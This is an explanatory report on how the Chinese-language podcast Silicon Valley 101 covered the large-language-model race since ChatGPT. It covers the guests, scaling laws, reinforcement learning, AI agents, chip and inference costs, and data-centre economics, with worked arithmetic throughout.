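# Hongjun's Silicon Valley 101 interviews on the large-model race since ChatGPT

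## What are these interviews, and who speaks in them?

Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101) is a Chinese-language technology podcast that the journalist Hongjun (泓君) started on 10 February 2020. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the show has repeatedly covered large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals. These networks learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of the guests are Chinese speakers who work in the United States as researchers, engineers, founders or investors. They discuss how the models improve, which company is ahead and how much depends on computing power.

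The show covered language models before most of the public had heard of them. Its 23rd episode, in July 2020, was about GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT by more than two years, and described it as a technology that would shape the next five to ten years or longer. By mid-2026, 硅谷101's *Episode Archive* had reached 247 episodes, a little over three a month. AI is only one of the show's subjects. Of the sixteen episodes from mid-August to mid-December 2025, three concern AI agents or the data centres that models run on, four concern robots or digital humans, and nine cover other topics, such as hair loss, trading cards, Japanese restaurant chains and the bidding for Warner Bros. The median length of the sixteen episodes is about seventy minutes.

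Pod Engine's directory entry, *硅谷101*, carries the show's own description, which presents the programme as in-depth interviews, initiated by Hongjun, that share the newest technology, knowledge and ideas. The description opens with failure, betrayal and being misunderstood, and with the remark that Silicon Valley's spiritual leaders were never perfect. That interest in character shows in the AI episodes too. E131 (22 November 2023; the E-numbers are the show's own) told the story of OpenAI's board crisis mainly from the viewpoint of the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

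The show notes for E238 (25 May 2026) on Apple Podcasts' *Technology* page describe Hongjun as the founder of Silicon Valley 101 and head of the podcast, and list her as the episode's host and supervising producer. They set out the question, introduce the guests with their job titles, outline the conversation minute by minute and end with a short glossary. In the notes for E239 (12 June 2026), the team corrected an error after listeners pointed out that SpaceX's Starship burns liquid methane, and explained why one of the episode's calculations did not depend on the fuel. The same page placed the show seventh in a list of technology podcasts whose other six entries were all in English.

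Hongjun often chooses her subject, and sometimes her guest, from the news. She invited the three founders of Creao, a Silicon Valley start-up, onto E238 after an article by one of them drew around a million readers on X. She recorded E239 as SpaceX prepared to list its shares, with a former SpaceX executive who had already been on the show several times. E179 (5 February 2025), on the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, appeared nine days after DeepSeek's success caused the chip maker Nvidia's share price to fall. Interviews made this quickly are a good record of what informed people believed that week, but they are less reliable about what had actually happened, because the guests often spoke before the companies had published much.

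### Who is asking the questions

Hongjun shares the presenting with colleagues. Liu Yiming (刘一鸣) hosts some audio episodes, including one from April 2025 on the rocket company Rocket Lab, listed on Pod Engine. Chen Qian (陈茜) presents much of the video work, which goes out under the same name. The videos have their own audience. In a lecture on the history of AI at Sichuan University's library, Hu Lin (胡琳, 2025) cited two of them from 2023, both about OpenAI, alongside books and a New York Times article. Comments on OpenAI that people remember from "Silicon Valley 101" may well come from a video presented by one of Hongjun's colleagues.

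The public listings are an unreliable guide to who speaks in each episode. The episode archive gives dates, lengths and summaries but no hosts. Its tags mix the people in the studio with the people under discussion. E131, for example, is tagged with Chen Qian, but also with its subjects, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. Pod Engine names hosts, but it lists He Bi as both host and guest of one April 2025 episode.

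This report attributes opinions to the guests who voiced them and text from the show notes to the show. It identifies Hongjun as the interviewer only where a credit names her. Among the core AI episodes below, the listings credit her for E238 and E239.

### The basic terms

A few terms recur in nearly every conversation. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that a company uses to train or run a model. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Their training begins with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict data. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem, and receives a reward when the result is right.

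Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A company pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every request, so a start-up with many users can go broke on a model it did not train. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser, so one user request can require a lot of inference. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as able as people across most tasks. Speakers define it differently, so two guests who disagree about when it will arrive may mean different things by it.

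The scaling law needs a little arithmetic. It is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data or model size grows. For compute, a simple version is

error = a × C^(-b)

where C is the compute, a is a constant that sets the starting level and b fixes how quickly the error falls. Take b = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left, so a hundred times the compute brings the error down by about 21% in all. Halving it would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million times.

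This version ignores the floor on error. No model can predict text perfectly, because people don't write predictably. With the floor included, the total error falls by somewhat less than these figures. The formula also doesn't show how useful a cut in error would be. Predicting the next word 11% better might make a barely noticeable difference, or it might enable a model to write working software. People who accept the same curve can therefore still disagree about whether the next tenfold increase in spending makes sense.

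Companies have moved along such curves in very large steps. According to Hu's lecture, OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, had 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later, nearly 1,600 times as many.

### The core episodes

The table lists the episodes most relevant to the race between the model companies. A dash means the show's public listing names nobody, and "tag" marks a person whose name appears only among the tags.

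| Episode | Date | Host | Guests and employer at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E107 | 2023 | — | Probably Jim Fan, Nvidia | OpenAI's earliest years; AI images |
| E131 | 22 Nov 2023 | — | Chen Qian, Zhou Hengxing, Tao Fangbo (tags) | The OpenAI board crisis |
| E134 | 17 Dec 2023 | — | Zhou Zainan, Zhang Lu (tags) | OpenAI's governance compared with other non-profits |
| E145 | 28 Mar 2024 | — | Tian Yuandong, Meta | Transformers and the ambition to build AGI |
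| E153 | 4 June 2024 | — | — | Sam Altman and OpenAI's deeper problems |
| E162 | 6 Aug 2024 | — | Wu Yi, Tsinghua University | The Yao Class |
| E179 | 5 Feb 2025 | — | Chen Yubei (tag), University of California, Davis | DeepSeek's methods and Nvidia's share price |
| E192 | 24 May 2025 | — | Two former Google specialists | Google's recovery with its Gemini models |
| E201 | 25 July 2025 | — | — | OpenAI's agent and reinforcement learning |
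| E207 | 17 Sept 2025 | — | — | Agent start-ups and the cost of inference |
| E212 | 30 Oct 2025 | — | — | Data centres and American growth |
| E215 | 20 Nov 2025 | — | — | Who pays for data centres; electricity |
| E238 | 25 May 2026 | Hongjun | Cheng Kai, Peter Pang and Clark Gao, Creao | Running a company around AI agents |
| E239 | 12 June 2026 | Hongjun | Lewis Hong, Aris Fund; Liu Bingyan, rocket enthusiast | Data centres in orbit |

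The guest of 硅谷101's *E107: AI Explosion* is probably Jim Fan. A machine-written summary on the episode's page calls the guest "Jin Fang" and refers to "her" time at OpenAI in its early days, but Fan is a man, and the software probably misheard his name. The guest worked at OpenAI on Universe, a project to build a general agent that could play any game with a mouse and keyboard. This fits Fan, whom SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Jim Fan's profile on X / Twitter* describes as OpenAI's first intern and a director at Nvidia.

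### What each kind of guest is placed to know

Researchers inside the laboratories have seen the experiments. Tian Yuandong, the guest of E145, worked at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory, and 硅谷101 introduces all his research as an attempt to explain how neural networks work. Such researchers know which ideas failed and were never published, and how much tuning a published result needed. They know much less about what rival laboratories are doing, and their employers limit what they may reveal about their own. The two former Google specialists whom 硅谷101 lists for E192 could presumably talk more freely, but former employees' inside knowledge becomes outdated after they leave.

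University researchers have less compute and usually no product to defend. They are most useful when a company has published enough for outsiders to check its work, as DeepSeek had by the time of E179. 硅谷101's archive tags that episode with the name of Chen Yubei, a professor at the University of California, Davis.

E162 is partly about how so many Chinese speakers came to work in these laboratories. Its guest, Wu Yi, entered Tsinghua University's Yao Class in 2010, took a doctorate at Berkeley, worked at OpenAI, and later returned to teach in the class as an assistant professor. Andrew Yao (姚期智), a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, set up the class in 2005 as an experimental undergraduate programme. According to 硅谷101, students pass a strict selection and Yao himself draws up their course of study. The episode's title sums up the method as the most challenging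 problems plus enough freedom. Wu's path is a common one, in which students get through a competitive selection at eighteen, take an American doctorate and join an American laboratory, where some stay while others eventually go home.

Wu, a former student who now teaches in the class, is well placed to explain how it works but is not a neutral judge of how much the teaching matters. The programme admits some of the strongest students in China and would turn out strong graduates under almost any curriculum. The route also helps explain the show, because a Mandarin-speaking interviewer can reach people who trained together in China and then spread across competing American companies, and they can talk about their work in their first language. E201 discussed where specialists in reinforcement learning work.

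Founders know how models perform for customers and what they cost to run. In E238, Creao's founders discussed their harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, checks its work and feeds the results back. According to the notes on Apple Podcasts, AI writes 99% of the company's code, the system repairs more than half of all bugs automatically, the team releases new versions three to eight times a day, and a product cycle takes one day instead of six weeks. The founders also found that removing the product manager's role saved time, and that junior engineers adapted more easily than senior ones.

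The founders are well placed to report these first-hand facts about one small company. They are less able to judge how well the method would work elsewhere, and they have an interest in the answer because Creao's business depends on other firms wanting to work this way. The notes also include one founder's company e-mail address. But the conversation did include awkward points: large companies struggle to make the change because of compliance rules and the number of people involved, and Creao's developers now produce features faster than its market can absorb them.

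Investors judge the same companies by price. E142 (7 March 2024) was about whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was worth $20 billion given the data it could draw on from his other businesses, and E200 (16 July 2025) was about which agents deserved funding when money was plentiful and good projects were scarce. An investor can compare many companies' accounts, which a researcher cannot do, but he also gains if others come to share his view. Lewis Hong, who speaks in E239, is an investor and former SpaceX executive, so he knows rocket costs well and has a history with the firm whose plan he was assessing. Even so, the episode's verdict was that data centres in space are feasible in theory but do not yet make economic sense.

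Journalists mostly know what other people have told them, so they are weak witnesses on how a model works but good ones on a quarrel, where they can compare several accounts. E131 is the clearest example of this, and it also shows the risk of commenting early. It came out five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. According to Hu's chronology, OpenAI did not publish the findings of its own inquiry until March 2024, so the speakers had to explain the board's motives almost four months before the company gave its official account.

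## How do the guests think models will keep improving?

The earliest attempt at a general agent mentioned in the interviews predates useful language models. In 硅谷101's 2023 episode *AI Explosion* (E107), a guest who is probably Jim Fan recalled that OpenAI's founding members had very different research interests in its first years. His own project was Universe, which OpenAI released in December 2016. The software showed an agent the pixels on a screen, let it click and type as a person would, and used the game's score as its reward.

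An agent like this learns by trial and error, so it needs no human teacher. But it starts by pressing keys at random, which rarely leads to a reward. If a task takes eight correct actions in a row and the agent has ten plausible choices each time, guessing would succeed about once in 100 million attempts. Until the first success, the agent has nothing to learn from. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on Universe, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the project was far too early. He thinks an agent needs the knowledge in a language model before it can learn to use a computer.

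### Tian Yuandong on how networks learn

By March 2024, when Tian Yuandong appeared on E145, language models had that knowledge. 硅谷101 titled the episode, roughly translated, "The world changed by the transformer and humanity's ambition for AGI". Its tags include neural networks, synthetic data and Sora, the video generator that OpenAI had previewed six weeks earlier. The show notes list topics rather than arguments, but Tian had explained his reasoning on two of them in recent papers.

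The transformer's central operation is attention, which determines how much each earlier word counts when the model predicts the next one. The network turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current word's query with the keys of the words before it, then averages their values, with more weight on the better matches. The weight that word i gives to word j is

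weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where q_i is the query of word i, k_j is the key of word j, d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over every word that i can draw on. If three words have scores of 2, 0 and 0 after the division by √d, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the other two share the rest.

Earlier language networks mostly read one word after another. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, which suits the chips used for training and has let companies train on far more text. But the standard design compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

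The same design also works on other kinds of data. For Sora, OpenAI cut videos into small patches and treated them much as a language model treats words. Ethan He, who built video models at xAI, later argued that visual models now improve mainly because language models do, according to PodDeck's *#researcher*, a page of machine-written podcast summaries.

Tian studies questions such as how a network learns its attention weights. In *Scan and Snap* (2023), Tian, Wang, Chen and colleagues worked this out mathematically for a single-layer transformer. Attention starts evenly spread. Training then shifts it towards words that point to one particular next word, and away from common words that come before many different ones. For example, "Eiffel" makes "Tower" likely, while "the" could precede almost anything. After a while the shift slows sharply and leaves a nearly fixed pattern.

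The proof does not cover large models, which have dozens of layers. Still, it is relevant to two questions that a scaling law does not address: what the network has learned, and whether a better training method could teach it the same thing with fewer resources.

Synthetic data is computer-generated training material. Laboratories want it because the supply of good human writing is limited, but a model that trains on its own output may learn its own mistakes. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar, Su and colleagues (2024), a team at FAIR that included Tian, avoided this problem with a model called Searchformer. They ran a standard route-finding algorithm, A-star, on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, then trained a transformer to reproduce the algorithm's steps, including the dead ends.

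Next, the team had the model solve puzzles repeatedly, kept the runs that reached an optimal solution in fewer steps, and trained it again on those. The final model found an optimal solution to 93.7% of Sokoban puzzles it had not seen before and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original algorithm. The model could outperform the algorithm it learned from because a program can check a Sokoban solution with certainty. It is much harder to write a program that recognises a good essay or a sound business plan, and almost every later argument about how models will improve involves this problem of checking.

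### Reinforcement learning, from o1 to agents

OpenAI applied a related idea on a far larger scale in o1, released in September 2024. It used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long line of reasoning before answering. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more reasoning time per question, so companies could now use extra compute for either of these as well as for pretraining.

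Reinforcement learning worked for o1 but not for Universe because it needs some successful attempts to learn from. A pretrained model solves enough problems unaided to start learning, whereas an agent that presses keys at random almost never does. In one common version, the model tries the same problem several times, and training makes each attempt more or less likely according to its reward minus the group's average. Suppose two of ten attempts succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.2, so each success counts as +0.8 and each failure as −0.2. If all ten attempts fail, each counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

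The goal of an agent that can operate a computer returned in July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent. E201 came out eight days later. According to 硅谷101's description, the episode tests the new product from several angles, then discusses four basic designs for agents, how reinforcement learning trains them, and the technical obstacles to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The episode's tags include two competing agents, Manus and Genspark; a start-up called Pokee; and MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools.

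Agents act in different ways. An agent that controls a browser can in principle use any website, but it has to read the screen and click, which is slow and easy to get wrong. An agent with its own virtual computer can write and run programs. Calling another company's software directly, through a standard such as MCP, is usually faster and more reliable, but it only works if that company has opened its software to agents. ChatGPT Agent combined all three methods.

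Long tasks are difficult in any of these designs because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. An agent that corrects its own mistakes can do much better, which is one reason to train agents on whole tasks instead of single steps.

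But training on whole tasks makes rewards scarce. In an interview that PodDeck summarises, staff at the French company Mistral said they were designing their next training system for tasks in which a reward takes six hours to arrive. Karpathy compared learning from such rewards to sucking supervision through a straw. After hundreds of actions, the model gets a single number that doesn't show which actions were good.

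Labs have still put large amounts of compute into this stage. Luo Fuli, who leads large-model development at the Chinese company Xiaomi, told another podcast that in the age of agents, post-training (which includes reinforcement learning) takes as much compute as pretraining.

### Has scaling stopped?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about two weeks after E201. Disappointment with it led to the bluntest claim about scaling on Silicon Valley 101, made in a companion video that Chen Qian presented with several AI specialists as guests. According to PodDeck's summary, they said GPT-5 was a set of models joined by a router, which passes each question to one of them, rather than one much larger model. People in the industry joked that it was really "GPT-4.99". The launch had also gone badly, with muddled charts of coding test results, a wrong explanation of the Bernoulli effect and protests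 from users who wanted GPT-4o back.

The video's conclusion was that the scaling law had indeed hit a wall. It suggested three routes to the next breakthrough:

- reinforcement learning with a universal verifier, a system that could check answers in any field;
- models that learn from images and video as well as text, or that learn how the physical world behaves;
- new designs to replace the transformer, such as JEPA, which predicts abstract descriptions of data instead of the words or pixels themselves.

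GPT-5's disappointing performance is only weak evidence that scaling has hit a limit, though. OpenAI had to run it for hundreds of millions of users, so it had good reason to choose models that were cheap to serve, even if a bigger one might have done better. The case for a universal verifier is stronger, because many tasks lack the easily checked answers of the puzzles that Searchformer stuck to.

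Tian, whom Meta had laid off in October in a cut of 600 AI jobs, expressed his own doubts in an interview released on the video channel on 12 November 2025. The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025) reported that he cast doubt on traditional scaling laws and attributed conflicts inside Meta to a shortage of compute. PodDeck names no interviewer for this conversation or for Tian's return in 2026. Both belong to the video channel, so it is safest to treat them as companion interviews and not as Hongjun's own.

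According to PodDeck, Tian also discussed reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Further progress through fine-tuning requires people or a stronger model to supply good answers, while reinforcement learning requires only a reliable way to score the model's own answers. Tian said the most valuable thing he had gained from ten years at FAIR was research taste, a sense of which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. Such judgement would matter less if building larger models were the surest way to improve them.

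People who doubt scaling laws may mean that scaling is inefficient or that it has stopped working. It is easy to argue that scaling is inefficient, because each further cut in error takes many times more compute than the last, but it may still work. Researchers who have to compete for chips, as Tian's colleagues did, will notice the inefficiency long before anyone can show that more compute has stopped helping.

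Some specialists also found GPT-5 far more useful than it had seemed at launch. In an interview summarised by PodDeck, Alex Lupsasca, a black-hole physicist at OpenAI, said the model needed 30 minutes to reproduce a paper that had taken him a long time. He and his former doctoral supervisor, Andrew Strominger, later gave ChatGPT a particle-physics problem that had been stuck for a year. It found the answer before Strominger's plane landed, and proved it with a technique neither of them knew. Lupsasca has an interest in praising his employer's model, but his examples show that models could still gain valuable abilities while the public saw little change. It is unclear from them whether those gains came from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

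Progress also depends on more than compute. The simple formula assumes that training methods stay the same. To allow for better methods, one can add a factor A for their efficiency:

error above the floor = a × (A × C)^(-b)

Doubling A then helps as much as doubling the compute, C, so a lab that can't get more chips can still improve its models if its researchers find a better method.

Tian's doubts are easiest to defend if he meant that compute alone is an expensive way to make progress. Chen Qian's guests made a much stronger claim when they described a wall. To establish it, someone would have to train a series of models with increasing compute and find that the error no longer fell as the formula predicts.

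### Using AI to improve AI

Tian's next project aimed to find better methods automatically. About half a year after leaving Meta, he returned to the video channel as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up whose other founders include the AI researchers Richard Socher, Caiming Xiong and Tim Rocktäschel. It had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. According to PodDeck's summary, the company plans to use AI to optimise AI. PodDeck compares this to stepping on your right foot with your left, a reference to a Chinese joke about martial-arts heroes who climb into the air by stepping on their own feet. The company's first commercial product is to be automated research.

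*Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement by GV, the venture capital firm that co-led the investment in Recursive, describes a system that learns to improve its own code through an open-ended search for discoveries. GV wrote that scaling up pretraining is still producing massive gains in capability, and that Recursive's approach would complement it. GV describes progress as a series of S-curves, each of which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so the industry needs a new curve before the old one flattens. GV has an interest in both approaches, because it invested in Recursive and its parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google.

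Whether such a loop takes off depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. Suppose AI makes research 10% more efficient, and the improved AI then finds a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains level off at a total of 20%. If each round brings at least as much as the one before, progress continues until something else limits it, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take.

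Tian rated today's AI at about 0.5 on a scale of 10. Nobody can test that number without knowing what a 10 would look like, and as the founder of a company that sells improvement, Tian has a reason to see a lot of room for it. The conversation also covered what might follow AI's success in coding, and large companies that "distil" their employees, apparently by capturing what staff know in a form AI can use. If that works, companies would have training data that isn't available on public websites.

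Eric Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google DeepMind, has some direct evidence of how well AI does research. He used the coding agent Claude Code to rebuild AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, at a cost of about $10,000. In another interview that PodDeck summarises, he said that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models were very good at finding the best settings for an experiment but did not yet come up with different approaches to try. That missing ability is close to the research taste Tian said he had learned at FAIR. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so Jang's assessment may already be out of date.

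OpenAI has also described how its own researchers work. In *3 posts tagged “recursive-self-improvement”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had begun to use the initials RSI, for recursive self-improvement, sometimes without spelling them out. He said the best illustration that coding agents had taken off at OpenAI in 2026 was a chart of how they were changing daily work there.

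Heavy use of coding agents doesn't necessarily make research proportionally faster, because the work people still do limits the pace of each research cycle. Even if agents did half of all research work instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so research would go at most twice as fast.

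## Which companies do the guests think will lead, and what does compute decide?

In "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon" (November 2026), the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a simple check on the guests' judgements, but several of those were about which company makes money, and the ranking only compares models on a set of tests.

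### xAI and Musk's data

E142 (March 2024) is half about brain implants and half about xAI, which 硅谷101 calls impossible to ignore in the title. In the episode's one-line note, 硅谷101 asked whether xAI was worth $20 billion once Twitter, Tesla and Neuralink (Musk's brain-implant company) all supplied it with data. The listing doesn't give an answer. It also doesn't name the guest, an investor, so it is unclear whether they owned xAI shares.

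The three data sources differed greatly in how useful they were for a language model. Twitter supplied new human writing within seconds of an event. Tesla's road video is much more useful for a model that drives a car or controls a robot than for one that writes. Neuralink had put its first implant in a person less than six weeks before the episode, so its human data came from one person.

For an investor, xAI's earlier $20 billion valuation now looks cheap. Musk merged xAI with SpaceX in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. The podcast listing *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is 'the floor, not the ceiling'* describes the merger as a possible blueprint for a new Silicon Valley power structure. Before the merger, xAI had absorbed Twitter and sold new shares for tens of billions of dollars, so an early investor's stake had grown by much less than twelve times.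 Musk also controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid.

The data has not put xAI in the lead, since none of the top three models is its own. xAI made its fastest progress in hardware. Within six months of the episode, it had a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI work. According to a machine-written podcast summary on traeai, Musk has supplied 220,000 GPUs to Anthropic. The summary is unreliable, as it contradicts itself on whether the head of Google DeepMind joined Anthropic or only invested in it. If the figure is right, though, Musk's chips are helping the company at the top of the ranking.

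### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

In E179 (February 2025), its main episode on DeepSeek, 硅谷101 predicted that open models like DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run, would produce a boom in AI start-ups and so increase demand for GPUs. On that view, the fall in Nvidia's share price was puzzling.

DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out all the earlier experiments, but it was still small enough to suggest that laboratories had been buying more chips than they needed, which gave investors a reason to sell.

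The two views differ on how people respond to lower prices. If the cost of an answer falls by 90%, total spending rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. Usage did grow on that scale. Google's chief executive said in a speech that the company processed about 480 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month by May 2025, roughly fifty times as many as a year earlier (Pichai, 2025).

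In March 2026 Hongjun recorded E230 at Nvidia's annual conference. According to the notes in 硅谷101's *E230|1万亿收入预期背后* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected $1 trillion in orders for two generations of chips by the end of 2027. Huang was forecasting his own company's sales, but GPU demand had clearly risen, as the show predicted. How much of the rise came from open models is less clear, because companies with closed models were also buying large numbers of chips.

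DeepSeek became a serious competitor on price. In *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, the investor Tunguz quoted the start-up Lindy as saying that moving all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek v4 had saved it millions of dollars and improved results on many of its main tasks.

### Google's recovery

E192 (May 2025) appeared four days after the opening of Google's developer conference, I/O. 硅谷101 presented the episode as a comeback story, and the two former Google specialists were there to explain how the Gemini models had reached the top. The episode also considered, from a stock-market perspective, what the show called a fundamental change in Google's business model.

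Google had good evidence for the comeback that week. Gemini 2.5 Pro led every category on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Pichai also reported that Google's score there had risen by more than 300 points since the first Gemini Pro. LMArena uses a rating system like the one in chess, in which a lead of D points implies this chance of winning a vote:

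chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400))

With D = 300, the newer model should win about 85% of votes against the older one. But voters can prefer an answer for its style, so a lead on LMArena doesn't prove that a model reasons better.

Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do. Pichai said the latest, Ironwood, had ten times the performance of the previous generation, and he credited Google's infrastructure with helping to lower model prices. According to 硅谷101, the guests on E230 also thought highly of TPU systems, but considered Nvidia's position strong because its advantage had spread from its programming software, CUDA, to whole data-centre systems. One of them, Mark Ren, is a former Nvidia research director.

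The judgement that Google had recovered has held up. The Information reported that in late 2025 OpenAI was preparing a model code-named Garlic to counter Gemini 3. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth release in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis found that it matched Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Gemini 4 Carbon had ranked first on the same Artificial Analysis index three weeks earlier, when only selected users could try it.

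E192's title also refers to the "soul" of the Gemini effort, but the listing doesn't name this person. One candidate is Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who returned to Google in 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal. *Why Google Star AI Researcher Joined OpenAI, New OpenClaw Competitor* (The Information, June 2026) covered a departure that 小互, a commentator on X, identified as Shazeer's. 小互 also thought Gemini had lost momentum after briefly leading. Google's autumn releases contradict that, although Shazeer may have worked on them before he left.

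The claim about Google's business model is too vague to score. Google earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly shows fewer of those results. The week of I/O, Srinivasan (2025), who runs Google's advertising business, announced advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of search.

A year later, Google's *开启智能体商业新时代* (2026) described tests of two further formats. In one, a person asks for a low-maintenance way to make a home smell like a spa, and Gemini writes an advertisement that answers the question, labelled as sponsored. Google has changed where its advertisements appear and how it writes them, but advertisers still pay for them. Whether this is a fundamental change depends on how "fundamental" is defined.

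### Meta's shortage of compute

In the companion video interview of November 2025, Tian Yuandong, a former research scientist director at FAIR, said that conflicts over compute at Meta emerged as language models became the whole industry's main concern. The Star presented this competition for resources as the trigger for the layoffs.

Large training runs make such conflicts likely because each one ties up a huge block of chips for weeks or months. If a company with 100,000 chips increases its main model's share from 60,000 to 80,000, the other teams lose half their compute, falling from 40,000 chips to 20,000.

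This helps reconcile Tian's story with a very different picture of Meta from four months earlier. SemiAnalysis (2025), a chip research firm, wrote that Meta was building multi-billion-dollar GPU clusters in tents and going from "GPU-poor to GPU-filthy-rich on a per researcher basis". It expected Meta's training compute to rival OpenAI's. Chips that a company plans to install don't help a team that needs them now, and the new ones may go to a different team. Dismissing researchers also raises the average number of GPUs per researcher. Fortune (2025) reported the 600 cuts and wrote in its headline that Meta was hiring more people at the same time.

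Tian had just lost his job and knew FAIR's side of the dispute best, so his account needs some outside support. Jiaxun Cui's case supports only part of it. According to Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up*, Tian apologised publicly to Cui, whom he had recommended for Meta's reinforcement learning team. Cui never got to do that research, spent months in "endless departmental restructuring" and then lost the job. Constant reorganisation can waste a researcher's time even when the company has plenty of chips.

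Tian was explaining past events, so a later ranking can't show whether he was right. But Meta and xAI both spent enormous sums on chips and neither had a model in the top three in November 2026, so compute on that scale doesn't guarantee a leading model, though it may be necessary for one.

### The missing episode on Anthropic

The show gave little attention to Anthropic, whose model came first. Neither Anthropic nor Claude appears in any episode title or tag in 硅谷101's listings from late May to mid-December 2025. "Claude" is a tag on E177 (January 2025), in which university students discuss the AI tools they use.

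Anthropic appears again in E225 (13 February 2026), about software companies that had lost hundreds of billions in market value. 硅谷101 described the episode as an analysis of how agents are ending the era of software tools. Anthropic thus comes up because of its product's effects on other companies. A listener would learn far more from the episode titles about OpenAI's and Google's prospects than about Anthropic's.

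### From the price of a chip to the price of an agent

E207 (September 2025) covered how founders of agent companies could survive high inference costs while the model companies moved into their markets. The listing gives no figures for those costs, but a worked example with illustrative round numbers can show how the price of a chip affects what the customer pays.

Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and building, and lasts four years. If it is in use 70% of the time, it runs for about 24,500 hours, at $1.63 an hour. The chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, which adds 12 cents an hour if electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. At 1,000 tokens a second, the chip processes 3.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about 49 cents to produce. Suppose the model company sells a million tokens for $1.

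An agent company then buys those tokens in large quantities, because at every step its agent sends the whole history of the task back to the model. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a task of 20 steps takes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens,

which cost 21 cents. A customer who runs 100 such tasks a month costs the start-up $21, more than a $20 subscription brings in.

Agents' heavier token use can outweigh the fall in token prices. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) says that token prices fall roughly tenfold a year for the same quality, but estimates that agents use about 50 times as many tokens as a chat. A customer who switched from chatting to using agents over that year would therefore cost about five times as much to serve.

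Start-ups can reduce the bill in other ways. Some model companies charge up to 90% less for text the model has already processed. In the 20-step task, 190,000 of the 210,000 tokens are repeats, so a 90% discount would cut the cost from 21 cents to about 4. A start-up can also send easy steps to a cheaper model. NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* claims that companies running open models on its Blackwell chips can cut token costs by up to a factor of ten. This is a best-case figure from the company that sells the chips.

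E207's claims about both pressures on founders were right. In 2026 Tunguz found that the smartest models were getting more expensive and that the labs were building more applications themselves. He also quoted Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, as saying that it had in some cases kept its costs roughly flat by sending work to cheaper models, even as its token use grew exponentially.

### Data centres, electricity and finance

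The episode title with the boldest claim about compute is E212's (October 2025), "The trillion-dollar infrastructure era of AI data centres: US GDP growth depends entirely on it". In the accompanying note, 硅谷101 said more mildly that a very small number of technology companies, together with financial giants, were having a disproportionate effect on the economy.

In 2025, Latitude Media similarly suggested that the top technology companies might be propping up the economy on their own. The economist Jason Furman had calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of that year.

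That calculation counted all company spending, including spending on foreign goods. GDP measures production inside a country, so statisticians subtract imports. When an American company installs an imported chip worth $30,000, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, and GDP doesn't change. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money went on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom raised the estimate to about 0.6%. The title of E212 was therefore wrong. The milder claim in its note is still reasonable, since a few companies caused even this smaller increase.

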